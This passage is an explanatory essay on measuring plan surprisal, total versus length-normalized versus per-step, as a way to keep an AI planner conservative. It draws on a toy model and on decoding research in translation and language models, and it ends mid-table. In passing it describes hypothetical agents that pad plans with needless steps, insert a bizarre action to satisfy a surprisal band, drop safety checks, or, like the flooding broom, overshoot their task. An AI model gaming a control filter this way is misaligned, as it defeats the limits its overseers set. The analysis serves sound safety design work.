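# Length normalization of surprisal and the length of an agent's plans

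## Surprisal, typical sequences and the advice to choose unsurprising plans

An AI system that searches for solutions normally keeps the one that scores best. Some AI safety researchers distrust this, because the best-scoring solution is often strange, and strange solutions tend to have effects that nobody thought to score. One proposed remedy is to have the system pick solutions that are unsurprising under some probability distribution, such as a model of what people would do. When the solutions are plans, which can be short, long or endless, the designer must also decide how to measure surprise, because a longer plan has more steps that can add to it. The designer can limit the surprise of the whole plan, the average surprise per step, or the surprise of every single step. Dividing the plan's total surprise by its number of steps to get the average is called length normalization, and whether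 the designer does this greatly affects how long the agent's plans can get.

### The advice and where it comes from

The advice comes from a piece of fiction by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. It lists the principles that an invented civilization would follow if it had to build a powerful but limited AI in a hurry. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it or shut it down. One principle, "conservatism", is to use an ordinary banana rather than a genetically engineered superbanana whenever the ordinary one will solve the problem. Yudkowsky applies this to a system searching among solutions, which should "choose an unsurprising one relative to your probability distribution", but not the least surprising one.

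Yudkowsky has two reasons for the qualification. First, a solution with extremely low surprise is still extreme, and may be weird in other ways. This is the list's general objection to hard optimization, which also applies to minimizing surprise. A search for the very best solution ends up in some corner of the space of solutions, where pushing one quality to an extreme pushes correlated qualities to extremes too. Second, an unusual task ought to have a solution that is at least a little unusual, so a system that minimizes surprise may miss the solutions that work.

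The list is not a specification. Yudkowsky introduced it in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) as one afternoon's writing, about 2,000 words of a co-written online novel. In the same post he credits quantilization, a related but more exact idea, to the researcher Jessica Taylor. The passage on conservatism leaves open what the distribution ranges over, how to measure surprise, and how far above the minimum a solution's surprise should be. But Yudkowsky wants the principle to hold for every subtask of the system's thinking, and solutions to subtasks vary in length.

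Another principle on the list, "taskishness", covers the length of plans. The system's task and each of its subtasks should be limited in space, time, and the knowledge and effort they take. The system may use "for" loops, which run a set number of times, but not "while" loops, which run for as long as some condition holds. It looks for ten members of a category, never for all of them. It thinks until it has a strategy or until five minutes are up, whichever comes first. Yudkowsky's cautionary example is an animated broom ordered to fill a cauldron. Its owner does not specify how long the cauldron has to stay full, or that a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron is as good as 99.99%, and the broom floods the workshop. Fetching one more bucket of water is a very ordinary step, but the broom's plan sets no limit on the number of buckets.

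So the list does not rely on unsurprisingness to keep plans short. Whether a limit on surprise shortens them anyway depends on the arithmetic.

### Surprisal and the chain rule

Information theory has a standard measure of surprise. The surprisal of an event with probability p is

−log₂ p

and its unit is the bit. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has none. For plans, the probabilities come from a reference distribution, a probability distribution over whole plans against which the designer measures surprise.

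A plan is a sequence of steps, and the chain rule of probability breaks its probability into one factor per step:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditioned on all the steps before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a plan's total surprisal is the sum of its steps' surprisals. A step that would be surprising on its own can add almost no surprisal if the earlier steps made it predictable.

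When plans vary in length, the rule must also count stopping as a step. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), a paper on generating text, stresses that a model of strings must include a special symbol for the end of the string, because otherwise its probabilities cannot sum to one. Without an end symbol, the probabilities of all one-step sequences sum to one, those of all two-step sequences sum to one again, and so on for every length. With an end symbol, stopping is a possible outcome at each draw, so it has a probability, called the stop probability, and hence a surprisal. A plan of n actions that ends therefore has n + 1 steps.

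### Entropy, entropy rate and the typical set

The entropy H of a single draw is its expected surprisal, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. For a process that goes on producing symbols, the matching quantity is the entropy rate, the entropy of the first n symbols divided by n, in the limit of large n:

H = lim (1/n) H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

If the draws are independent and all follow the same distribution, the entropy rate is the entropy of one draw. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, also work out a case with memory, a chess king that moves at random on an empty board. The king has 8 possible moves in the interior, 5 at an edge and 3 in a corner, so the entropy of its next move is 3, 2.32 or 1.58 bits respectively. Weighted by how often the king visits each kind of square, the rate is about 2.77 bits per move. Some processes have no entropy rate. Cover and Thomas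 describe a random binary sequence that alternates between long stretches of fair coin flips and exponentially longer stretches in which every symbol is certain. Its average entropy per symbol keeps rising and falling without converging.

Where the rate does exist, and the process is stationary (its statistics do not depend on position) and ergodic (one long sample is enough to reveal those statistics), a strong regularity holds. Long samples nearly all have an average surprisal close to the entropy rate. This is the asymptotic equipartition property:

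−(1/n) log₂ p(X₁, …, Xₙ) → H as n grows

Cover and Thomas summarize the asymptotic equipartition property as "Almost all events are almost equally surprising". Claude Shannon proved it for independent draws in 1948, and Brockway McMillan and Leo Breiman later extended the proof to ergodic processes with a finite set of symbols. *Asymptotic Equipartition Properties* (Weissman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) gives a proof for independent draws that takes only a few lines. The surprisal per symbol is an average of n independent surprisals, each with mean H, so by the law of large numbers it converges to H.

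For a length n and a tolerance ε, the typical set contains every sequence of n symbols whose average surprisal is within ε of H. As n grows, the set's total probability approaches one. It has roughly 2^(nH) members, each with a probability of roughly 2^(−nH). Unless all symbols are equally likely, these members make up a fraction of all n-symbol sequences that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

The most probable sequence is often not in the typical set. Meister and colleagues use the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Heads has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and tails 1.32 bits, and the entropy is 0.97 bits per flip. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which has a total surprisal of 73.7 bits. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has 97.1 bits, which makes it about 11 million times less probable. But there are more than 10^28 sequences with 60 heads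 and only one with 100, so the coin produces exactly 60 heads about 8% of the time and 100 heads practically never. The all-heads sequence averages 0.74 bits per flip, 0.23 below the entropy, so the typical set excludes it if the tolerance is smaller than that difference.

MacKay (2003), in the textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem*, prints 15 random strings of 100 symbols from a source that emits a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 0 otherwise. Such strings have an entropy of 46.9 bits, and the samples have surprisals between 37.3 and 65.9 bits. The most probable string, all zeros, has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits. This is something like a formal counterpart to Yudkowsky's first reason, because the least surprising sequence is highly unrepresentative of the source. Whether it is also "weird in other ways", as he suspects, depends on the symbols' effects in the world.

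MacKay also warns about the word "equipartition". His fifteen samples differ by up to 28.6 bits, so the most likely is about 400 million times as probable as the least likely. Typical sequences have similar surprisal per symbol, but their total surprisal varies much more. If the typical set is to keep the same guaranteed share of the probability as the sequence length n grows, the tolerance per symbol can shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so the permitted spread in total surprisal grows in proportion to √n.

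A limit on surprise might also need a lower bound. Cover and Thomas compare the typical set with the smallest set that holds nearly all the probability. The smallest set includes the single most probable sequence, such as all heads or all zeros, which the typical set excludes. The two sets are about equal in size, to first order in the exponent, and overlap heavily, so someone drawing sequences at random would hardly notice which one was being used. But a search can pick out one sequence in 10^28 if that sequence scores well. Omitting the lower bound is therefore harmless in sampling but may do considerable harm in search, which is what Yudkowsky's advice concerns.

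### One length at a time

All of these results compare sequences of the same length. Meister and colleagues define the typical set over sequences "of length exactly T", and the textbooks do the same with n. The 60% coin has one typical set for 100 flips, in which a sequence has about 97 bits of surprisal, and another for 200 flips, in which a sequence has about 194. The theory doesn't rank a typical 100-flip sequence against a typical 200-flip sequence, because they are outcomes of different experiments and the probabilities sum to one separately for each length.

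An end symbol lets one probability distribution cover plans of every length, but it also removes the assumptions on which the equipartition property rests. Meister and colleagues point out that a process which reaches an end and stays there cannot be ergodic, since no other symbol can follow. The entropy rate also stops being a useful standard of comparison. If the whole plan has a finite entropy, say 39 bits, dividing that by an ever longer stretch of time gives a rate that approaches zero, so a plan with "average surprisal close to the entropy rate" would have almost no surprisal.

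They get around this by letting the process keep producing symbols after the end symbol. If it starts afresh each time, the output is an endless stream of plans, and the equipartition property holds again, but for the stream rather than for each plan. Suppose one symbol in twenty is an end symbol. A stretch of 2,000 symbols then contains about a hundred plans, and the property constrains the average over all hundred together, though any one of them may be two steps long or two hundred.

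A designer who wants to judge single plans of varying length therefore cannot use the typical set unchanged. The idea of "about as surprising as expected" still applies well enough, but the designer has to choose whether to compare total surprisal, average surprisal or the surprisal of single steps.

### The example model

A toy reference distribution illustrates the choices. It generates a plan through a series of independent draws. Each draw ends the plan with probability 0.05. Otherwise, it adds action A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4, or C or D with probability 1/8 each.

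| Outcome of a draw | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.2375 | 2.07 |
| C | 0.11875 | 3.07 |
| D | 0.11875 | 3.07 |
| end | 0.05 | 4.32 |

If plans could not end, the four actions would have surprisals of exactly 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The extra 0.07 bits for each action is −log₂ 0.95, the surprisal of the plan continuing. The plan "A, B, A, end" has a total surprisal of 1.07 + 2.07 + 1.07 + 4.32, about 8.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27%.

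The entropy per draw is 1.95 bits. A plan has 19 actions on average, or 20 draws counting the end symbol, so the mean total surprisal is 20 × 1.95, or 39 bits. Plan lengths vary a lot. About half of all plans have 13 actions or fewer, while roughly one in 170 has 100 or more. An unending plan has probability zero.

An ordinary plan is one whose actions occur in about their expected proportions: out of every eight, four are A, two are B, one is C and one is D. Its actions cost 1.82 bits each on average, so an ordinary plan with n actions has a total surprisal of

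1.82n + 4.32 bits

The figure of 1.82 is a little lower than the 1.95 bits per draw because the 1.95 average includes the end symbol, which is rare and so has high surprisal. At 19 actions the formula gives 39 bits, the same as the mean.

"Least surprising" can mean two things in this model. Over the whole distribution, the least surprising plan is the empty one, which ends at the first draw and has a surprisal of 4.32 bits. Among plans with exactly 19 actions, it is A repeated nineteen times, which has 24.7 bits and corresponds to the 100 heads in the coin example. Yudkowsky's qualification is sensible in both cases, since neither plan does more than repeat a single action.

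Surprisal also leaves out much of a plan's content. A plan of five A's and three C's has a surprisal of 14.6 bits, exactly the same as the ordinary mix of eight actions, even though it contains no B or D. Reordering the actions doesn't change the surprisal either. A limit on surprisal can exclude plans that are too improbable or too probable under the model, but it can't otherwise distinguish plans by what they do.

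Even an ordinary plan with 19 actions has a probability of only about two in a trillion. Elsewhere on his list, Yudkowsky suggests that the system should not normally reason about possibilities with a probability below 0.0001%, which corresponds to a surprisal of about 20 bits. He is referring to events in the world. A designer who applied the same threshold to plans would rule out a plan of average length made up entirely of ordinary actions.

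### Three rules

A designer who wants to turn the advice into a test for plans has at least three options.

The first is a total limit, which accepts a plan if its total surprisal is under a cap. A designer who heeds the warning about the least surprising solution would use a band instead. The cap or band is the same number of bits for every plan, whatever its length.

An average band uses length normalization. It divides the total surprisal by the number of steps and accepts the plan if the result lies within a tolerance ε of the expected value, which in the example model is 1.95 bits:

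| total surprisal / number of steps − 1.95 | ≤ ε

This is the condition that defines the typical set, except that the length can vary. For an unending plan, the average is the limit of the running average, if that limit exists.

An every-step band accepts a plan only if each step's surprisal is within ε of its expected value, which is the entropy of that step given the plan so far. Meister and colleagues based locally typical sampling, their method for generating text, on this condition.

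In the example model, the average band and the every-step band share a benchmark of 1.95 bits because every draw has the same distribution, but in general their benchmarks differ. Suppose the random king shuttles between two neighboring edge squares, away from the corners. Each move is one of five equally likely ones, so its surprisal is 2.32 bits, exactly the value expected there, and the walk falls within an every-step band at any tolerance. The walk's average surprisal is also 2.32 bits, which is 0.45 below the king's overall rate of 2.77, so the walk falls outside an average band with a tight tolerance. Meister and colleagues prove that the every-step condition implies the average one when draws are independent and identically distributed, but the king's draws are not independent, and the implication fails for this walk.

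All three rules filter the plans available to the agent, which may then search the remaining plans for the one it likes best. We therefore need to check more than how each rule treats the plans that the reference distribution usually produces, because the agent may want a plan that the distribution almost never produces. Long plans are the obvious example. For each rule, we should check whether it accepts an ordinary plan of several hundred actions, and whether it also accepts a plan like the broom's, which always adds another bucket.

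## Limiting the surprisal of the whole plan

A limit on total surprisal treats a whole plan as a single event and restricts how improbable that event may be. Researchers have rarely studied such limits directly, but they have extensively studied the extreme case, searching for the sequence with the lowest total surprisal. Machine translation systems searched this way for years and tended to produce translations that were too short.

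### A total that can only grow

No step has a probability above one, so no step has a negative surprisal, and continuing a plan can never lower its total surprisal. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, similarly explains that short sentences are preferred because each added word multiplies the sentence's probability by another probability. In the example model, every action adds at least 1.07 bits, so the empty plan is the most probable, with a probability of 0.05. The next most probable plan, a single A followed by the end symbol, has a probability of about 0.024.

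A plan's total surprisal grows as the plan continues, but a longer plan can have less surprisal than a different, shorter one. This can happen when the shorter plan stops at an odd place, because its end symbol then has high surprisal. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched for the most probable English translation of a Chinese headline at several fixed lengths. The best one with 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." It was more probable than the best translations with 6, 8 or 10 tokens, but the empty translation was more probable than any of them.

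### Beam search

A translation program cannot score every possible output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more outputs of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. The simplest shortcut is greedy search, which takes the most probable next token at every step. Beam search keeps several candidates instead of one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out a version with four steps, which in terms of plans and surprisal are:

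1. Start with a single candidate that has no steps and a surprisal of zero.
2. Extend each unfinished candidate with every possible next step, the end symbol included, and add that step's surprisal. Leave finished candidates as they are.
3. Keep the n candidates with the lowest totals and drop the rest.
4. If the best candidate is finished, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The number n is the beam width. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a width of 2 to 5 for most practical purposes.

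In the example model, a beam of width 2 keeps A and B after the first draw. Ending immediately has a surprisal of 4.32 bits, the highest of the five outcomes, so the search drops the empty plan, even though it is the most probable plan. At every later draw, two ways of continuing have lower surprisal than any way of ending, so the search keeps extending a row of A's until the program reaches its maximum length.

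A wider beam has room for the empty plan, which stays at 4.32 bits while its unfinished rivals grow:

| Draws so far | Best unfinished plan | Its surprisal (bits) | Unfinished plans below 4.32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.07 | 4 |
| 2 | A, A | 2.15 | 8 |
| 3 | A, A, A | 3.22 | 4 |
| 4 | A, A, A, A | 4.30 | 1 |
| 5 | A, A, A, A, A | 5.37 | 0 |

After the second draw, eight unfinished plans rank ahead of the empty one, so a beam needs a width of at least nine to keep the empty plan. A beam that wide returns the empty plan after the fifth draw, while a narrower beam always returns a plan of the maximum length. In this model, widening the beam therefore changes the result from a plan of the maximum length to an empty one, and no width returns a plan like those the model usually generates.

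### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne wanted to know which translation a program would return if its search made no mistakes. They first run beam search to get a complete translation and use its probability as a threshold. The program then explores one possible translation at a time, token by token, and abandons it as soon as its probability falls below the threshold, since further tokens can only lower the probability. Whenever the program finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's probability. It also tries the end symbol first at every position, which often raises the threshold early.

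The same method quickly gives an answer for the example model. The threshold is the surprisal of the end symbol, 4.32 bits. Only 17 unfinished plans (the sum of the table's last column) have less surprisal than that, and finishing any of them would add another 4.32 bits.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the exact search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test. Their translation model was a Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human translation.

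| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where the search missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, including nearly every sentence longer than 40 tokens. A larger and better Transformer still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences. The usable translations came from search errors, in which the search missed the most probable output. Making the beam ten times as wide removed few of these errors, which still occurred for 53.6% of sentences at width 100.

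Next, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted the length. Exact search is much slower under such restrictions, so they dropped sentences that took longer than a day. When they required each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence, many outputs landed just above the minimum, at 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. Forbidding the empty output had mostly moved the problem to the next shortest ones. They also fixed the length exactly, and tried length normalization, on the 48.3% of sentences that they could finish:

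| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, at the length of the beam's output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, at the length of the human translation | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam, width 10, length normalized | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact, length normalized | 36.4 | 1.03 |

Among translations of the same length, the most probable was as good as the beam's output, or slightly better. Comparing probabilities across lengths caused the damage. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that length normalization corrects the length without fixing the model, because normalized exact search still scores below ordinary beam search. But a gap of 0.6 points, measured on less than half of the test set, is weak evidence for that conclusion. They are more convincing when they complain more broadly that a system that works only because its search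 fails is not doing what its designers intended.

### Why the empty output ranks first

Total surprisal grows with length, which favors short outputs but does not guarantee that the empty output ranks first. A translation model could learn to end at the first position with a probability of only one in a trillion. The empty output ranks first when that probability is too high, when every good long output has too low a probability, or both.

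Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, attribute length bias to label bias, a weakness of models that generate a sequence step by step. The probabilities of all continuations of a given beginning must sum to one, so if a model overrates a beginning, no later step can correct the mistake. They illustrate this with a toy translator that turns the French "un hélicoptère" into English word by word and must choose between "a" and "an" before producing the noun. After "a", it divides the probability among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", but after "an", it gives all of it to "autogyro". "An autogyro" can therefore be the most probable phrase even though "a" was the more likely first word. An end symbol is the extreme case because only one continuation is possible after it, so an early ending keeps all of its probability.

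The probability of ending at once therefore sets what Murray and Chiang call a "budget". The whole log-probability of a correct translation has to fit within this budget, so the model must in effect estimate the total correctly at the first position. In one of their examples, the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1 and ranks only 622nd after the first step, but by the third step the log-probability of the correct translation has fallen below −10.1. They also found that correcting the length removes most of the harm from wide beams.

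Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to the term "label bias" because it strictly applies only when a model must assign probabilities before it has all of its input, and a translation model has the whole source sentence at every step. Murray and Chiang acknowledge this difference, and argue only that a model can still get an early probability wrong. The budget doesn't depend on such errors, though. The example model's probabilities are correct by definition, and a plan with a single action already exceeds its budget of 4.32 bits.

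Training can also push models toward short outputs. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, point out that the usual training objective works on one token at a time. If the wrong answer is one token long, only the first position directly separates it from the right answer. The right answer loses a little more probability at each later position, and the objective doesn't ensure that it stays more probable than the wrong one. Sountsov and Sarawagi tested this on artificial data in which the most common right answer had a probability of 0.54, whatever its length, and a one-token wrong answer had a probability of 0.4. The model learned the correct ranking when trained without regularization (a penalty on large parameters). With a moderate penalty, it ranked the wrong answer first whenever the right one was longer than two tokens.

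Label smoothing, another common training technique, has a similar effect. To prevent overconfidence, it sets the training target for the correct next token at, say, 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured the effect in a German–English system. Smoothing lowered the average log-probability per token of a correct translation from −0.40 to −0.51. For a 20-token translation, the total falls from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation had a log-probability of −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so it is less probable than the 20-token translation without smoothing but more probable with it.

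Smoothing is only part of the explanation. At a log-probability of −0.40 per token, a correct translation of 23 tokens still scores lower than the empty one. When Shi and colleagues turned smoothing off, the share of empty outputs in a test of 200 sentences fell only from 52.5% to 43%. They found that the end symbol was a second cause. A model uses the same symbol to end sentences of every length, and what it learns about ending after 20 tokens carries over to ending after none. They therefore gave each length its own end symbol. The log-probability of the empty translation dropped from −9.41 to −30.7, and only 2.5% of outputs were empty, but the translations were still about a quarter too short on average.

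The last explanation is that many good long answers have to share the probability, so each gets very little, even without training errors. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from several models. On news sentences, the samples for German and English together covered only 7% to 9% of the probability on average, and for many sentences no translation appeared twice. On text like the training data, the samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search usually gave shorter ones. For most sentences, the empty translation never appeared among the 1,000 samples, and where it did, it appeared 1.2 times on average. So when the empty translation was the most probable one, it still had very little probability, and each good translation had even less.

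*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, where a sentence has few right answers. The models for both tasks had the same network design and were trained without label smoothing. In grammar correction, the most probable output had 40% of the probability on average. Beam search found it at every width above 10, and widening the beam did not reduce quality. In translation, quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply.

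Yoshida and colleagues show that even perfect training would not help. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and ten bad outputs make up a small share of the training data. If that share exceeds about 8 in 10^30, a perfectly trained model must assign its highest probability to a bad output, even when the share is so small that sampling from the model would almost never produce one. With only 20 good abstracts, the share would have to exceed one third.

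A small change to the example model has the same effect. Suppose the model ended a plan at the first draw with a probability of one in a million, and behaved as before from the second draw on. The empty plan would then have a surprisal of 19.9 bits. It would still be more probable than any particular ordinary plan with nine or more actions, and about half a million times as probable as one with 19.

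Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, reviews the explanations and finds them incomplete and inconsistent with one another. The effects of smoothing and of a shared end symbol matter less for a planner, because better training could remove them. But if the reference distribution models what people would do, it will contain many good ways of doing a job and only one way of doing nothing, and a more accurate model will not change that.

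### The most probable outputs of large language models

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA further trained to follow instructions. Some of the non-empty top-ranked responses had other faults, such as repeating the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty responses were mostly to factual questions with a single right answer, which fits the explanation from shared probability.

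*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding a model's most probable complete sequence is NP-hard. An efficient general method for exact search would therefore also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Much recent work on large models instead aims for high probability without trying to reach the maximum.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the power distribution, which raises each sequence's probability to a power α above one and rescales the results to sum to one. With α = 2, a sequence that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Their sampling method repeatedly regenerates the end of a draft and tends to keep the more probable versions. Without further training, models that used it nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics test and outperformed it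 on a programming test. Moderately low surprisal can apparently accompany good answers, even if the lowest surprisal does not. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) likewise reports that correct responses tend to be more probable, though the gain from favoring probable responses depends on the model and the task.

Karan and Du define their distribution over sequences of a set length. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a separate power distribution for each length, so that short answers are never weighed against long ones. Without this separation, squaring the probabilities of all plans in the example model raises the chance of an empty plan from 5% to 69% and reduces the average length from 19 actions to less than half an action.

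In practice, the effects on length are mixed. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compares methods on the Qwen3 models. Drawing many answers and keeping the most probable typically gave shorter answers than power sampling. Most methods gave similar lengths, but beam search gave very long outputs, whereas in translation it gave short ones. A possible reason is that a narrow beam repeatedly drops the end symbol, as it does in the example model. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing samplers fail to draw accurately from the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing, so results from power sampling are not a reliable test of that distribution.

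Choosing steps by their surprisal can also fail for reasons other than length. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) had three models reason step by step and used beam search to choose among the steps. They scored steps by perplexity, which averages surprisal over tokens and so gives no automatic advantage to short texts. Widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps provided the scores instead, the same search improved all three models' accuracy. They argue that a wider search finds more wrong steps that score well by luck, and that perplexity is too noisy a measure of correctness to screen them out.

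### From minimizing to limiting

A total limit only filters plans, so the agent need not minimize anything. The arithmetic that pulled the minimum toward the empty plan now sets a maximum length. Under a cap of K bits, an ordinary plan in the example model can have at most

n = (K − 4.32) / 1.82

actions, rounded down. A plan that repeats A can have more, since each A has only 1.07 bits.

| Rule | Ordinary actions allowed | Repetitions of A allowed | Share of the model's own plans that the rule rejects |
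|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 80 bits | up to 41 | up to 70 | 12% |
| Band of 39 ± 10 bits | 14 to 24 | 23 to 41 | 79% |
| Band of 39 ± 36 bits | up to 38 | up to 65 | 13% |

The cap of 80 bits, about twice the mean surprisal, accepts most of the model's plans. It also accepts the empty plan, which Yudkowsky's advice against the least surprising solution would rule out. The band of 39 ± 10 bits excludes the empty plan, but it also rejects about four in five plans drawn from the reference distribution. Roughly half of all plans are too short, and more than a quarter are too long. Most of the rejected plans are unusual only in their length, if at all.

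The last row widens the band to one standard deviation of the total surprisal, about 36 bits in this model. The lower edge is then 3 bits, which is below the surprisal of every possible plan, so the band acts only as a cap. Lengths vary so much in the example model that no band can both exclude the empty plan and accept most of the plans the model generates.

Research on text gives some support for using bands of one standard deviation. In *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that text seems human when its total surprisal is close to the expected value, and unnatural when the total is much higher or lower. They asked people to rate stories and news summaries, some written by humans and the rest generated by language models in several ways. For each prompt, they estimated the expected surprisal from 100 random samples. The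 best-rated texts fell within one standard deviation of this estimate more often than random samples did, and texts inside the band had higher average ratings than texts outside it.

This is mostly evidence for the lower edge of the band, because nearly all the methods that generated the texts favor probable ones, and fewer than 5% of the texts lay above the band. An agent would also search the band for whatever scored best on some other goal, and the texts the raters judged had not been selected that way.

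### What a cap does to a planner

A cap has a clear safety advantage because it can limit the length of a plan. In the example model, no plan with more than 70 actions passes a cap of 80 bits, however highly the agent values it, so the animated broom could carry at most 70 buckets. This limit holds because every step in the model has an appreciable surprisal, which is not true under every reference distribution.

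But the cap counts every step, including those that make a plan safer. An ordinary plan with 41 actions has a surprisal of 79.1 bits, which leaves 0.9 bits, too little for even one more A. To check the water level or ask its owner before going on, the agent would have to drop something else, and an agent that gives no credit for checking would leave out the check. The problem is smaller for precautions that people nearly always take than for optional ones, since a good model of people would assign low surprisal to taking the usual precaution and high surprisal to omitting it.

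The cap also limits only the total surprisal, regardless of how it is divided among the steps. Suppose the example model had one more action, E, with a tiny probability. A plan of E and the end symbol passes the cap if E has a surprisal of up to 75.7 bits, which means a probability of at least about one in 6 × 10^22. That surprisal is far above Yudkowsky's threshold of about 20 bits. A cap high enough to allow 41 ordinary actions therefore also allows a single action that people would practically never take.

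A two-sided band makes this worse for short plans. With a band of 39 ± 10 bits, a single-action plan passes only if its action has between 24.7 and 44.7 bits, which means a probability between about one in 27 million and one in 28 trillion. If one ordinary action is enough to do the job, the agent has to replace it with a bizarre one to pass. The agent could also pass by padding the ordinary solution with a dozen or more unneeded actions until the total reached 29 bits.

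Raising the cap admits longer plans but weakens the other protections. An ordinary plan with 300 actions has a surprisal of about 552 bits, so a cap of 80 bits rejects it. Raising the cap to 552 bits would admit this plan, but it would also admit a plan with more than 500 buckets of water, or a single act with a surprisal of 547 bits.

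## Dividing the surprisal by the number of steps

Under a cap of 80 bits, a plan of 300 ordinary actions fails only because it is long. Length normalization removes this obstacle. In the example model, an ordinary plan averages 1.89 bits per step at 40 actions and 1.83 bits at 300, so a rule based only on the average treats the two almost alike. Translation researchers similarly began dividing by length because their programs returned outputs that were too short, and they have since tried several other corrections.

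### Corrections used in translation

Each correction changes the score by which a program ranks its candidates. In the formulas below, s is a candidate's total surprisal and m is its number of steps, including the end symbol. The program looks for the lowest score. (Researchers usually write the same formulas with log-probabilities and look for the highest.)

| Correction | Score to minimize |
|---|---|
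| None | s |
| Division by length | s / m |
| Google's penalty | s / ((5 + m) / 6)^α |
| Word reward | s − r · m |
| Bounded word reward | s − r · min(m, l) |

Dividing the surprisal by the number of steps, m, gives the average surprisal per step and has no parameter to adjust. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google's engineers started with this method and then improved on it. They first divided by m^α instead, and found that an α between 0.6 and 0.7 usually worked best. Their final formula adds 5 to the length, which weakens the correction for short outputs. Setting α to zero turns the correction off.

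On an English–French development set, raising α from 0 to 0.8 increased BLEU from 30.3 to 31.2. The engineers also added a coverage penalty, which lowers the score of a translation that leaves out part of the source sentence. BLEU reached 31.4 with α and the penalty's weight both at 0.2, and fell to 27.2 with both at 1.0. They settled on 0.2 for each. With the coverage penalty discouraging omissions, the system needed very little correction for length.

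The word reward credits every step with a fixed amount r. *When to Finish?* (Huang, Zhao and Ma, 2018) stops the credit at a length l, set to 1.27 times the length of the source sentence because human translations in its Chinese–English data were that much longer on average. On the development set, a reward of 1.2 raised BLEU from 32.2 to 34.7 and output length from 88% to 97% of the human translations' length. Rewards between 1 and 1.5 gave almost the same quality.

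They bounded the reward so that they could tell when a search may stop. Total surprisal can only grow as words are added, so once a finished candidate has a lower total than every unfinished one, none of them can overtake it. Dividing by length or rewarding each word breaks this argument, since a candidate's score may then improve as it grows. With a bounded reward, a candidate can gain at most r · l in total, so the search can stop once even that much would not put any unfinished candidate ahead of the best finished one.

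Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, replaced the fixed ratio of 1.27 with a small network that predicts the length of the translation from the source sentence. They also tested plain division by length, which produced translations only 0.89 times as long as the human ones. Part of the shortfall came from ending the search too early, and a better stopping rule raised the length to 0.92 of the human length and BLEU on the test set from 34.1 to 35.0. Bounded rewards raised the length to about 0.98 and BLEU to about 35.8, whether or not the network predicted the length. At beam widths around 40, the predicted lengths gave a small advantage.

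### Wide beams with and without a correction

If total surprisal causes short translations, a correction for length should also keep wide beams from making translations worse. Murray and Chiang tested this on several language pairs. Their most extreme test used a Russian–English system trained on about a million sentences, with beam widths from 10 to 1,000.

| Score | BLEU, width 10 | BLEU, width 150 | BLEU, width 1,000 | Relative length, width 10 | Relative length, width 1,000 |
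|---|---|---|---|---|---|
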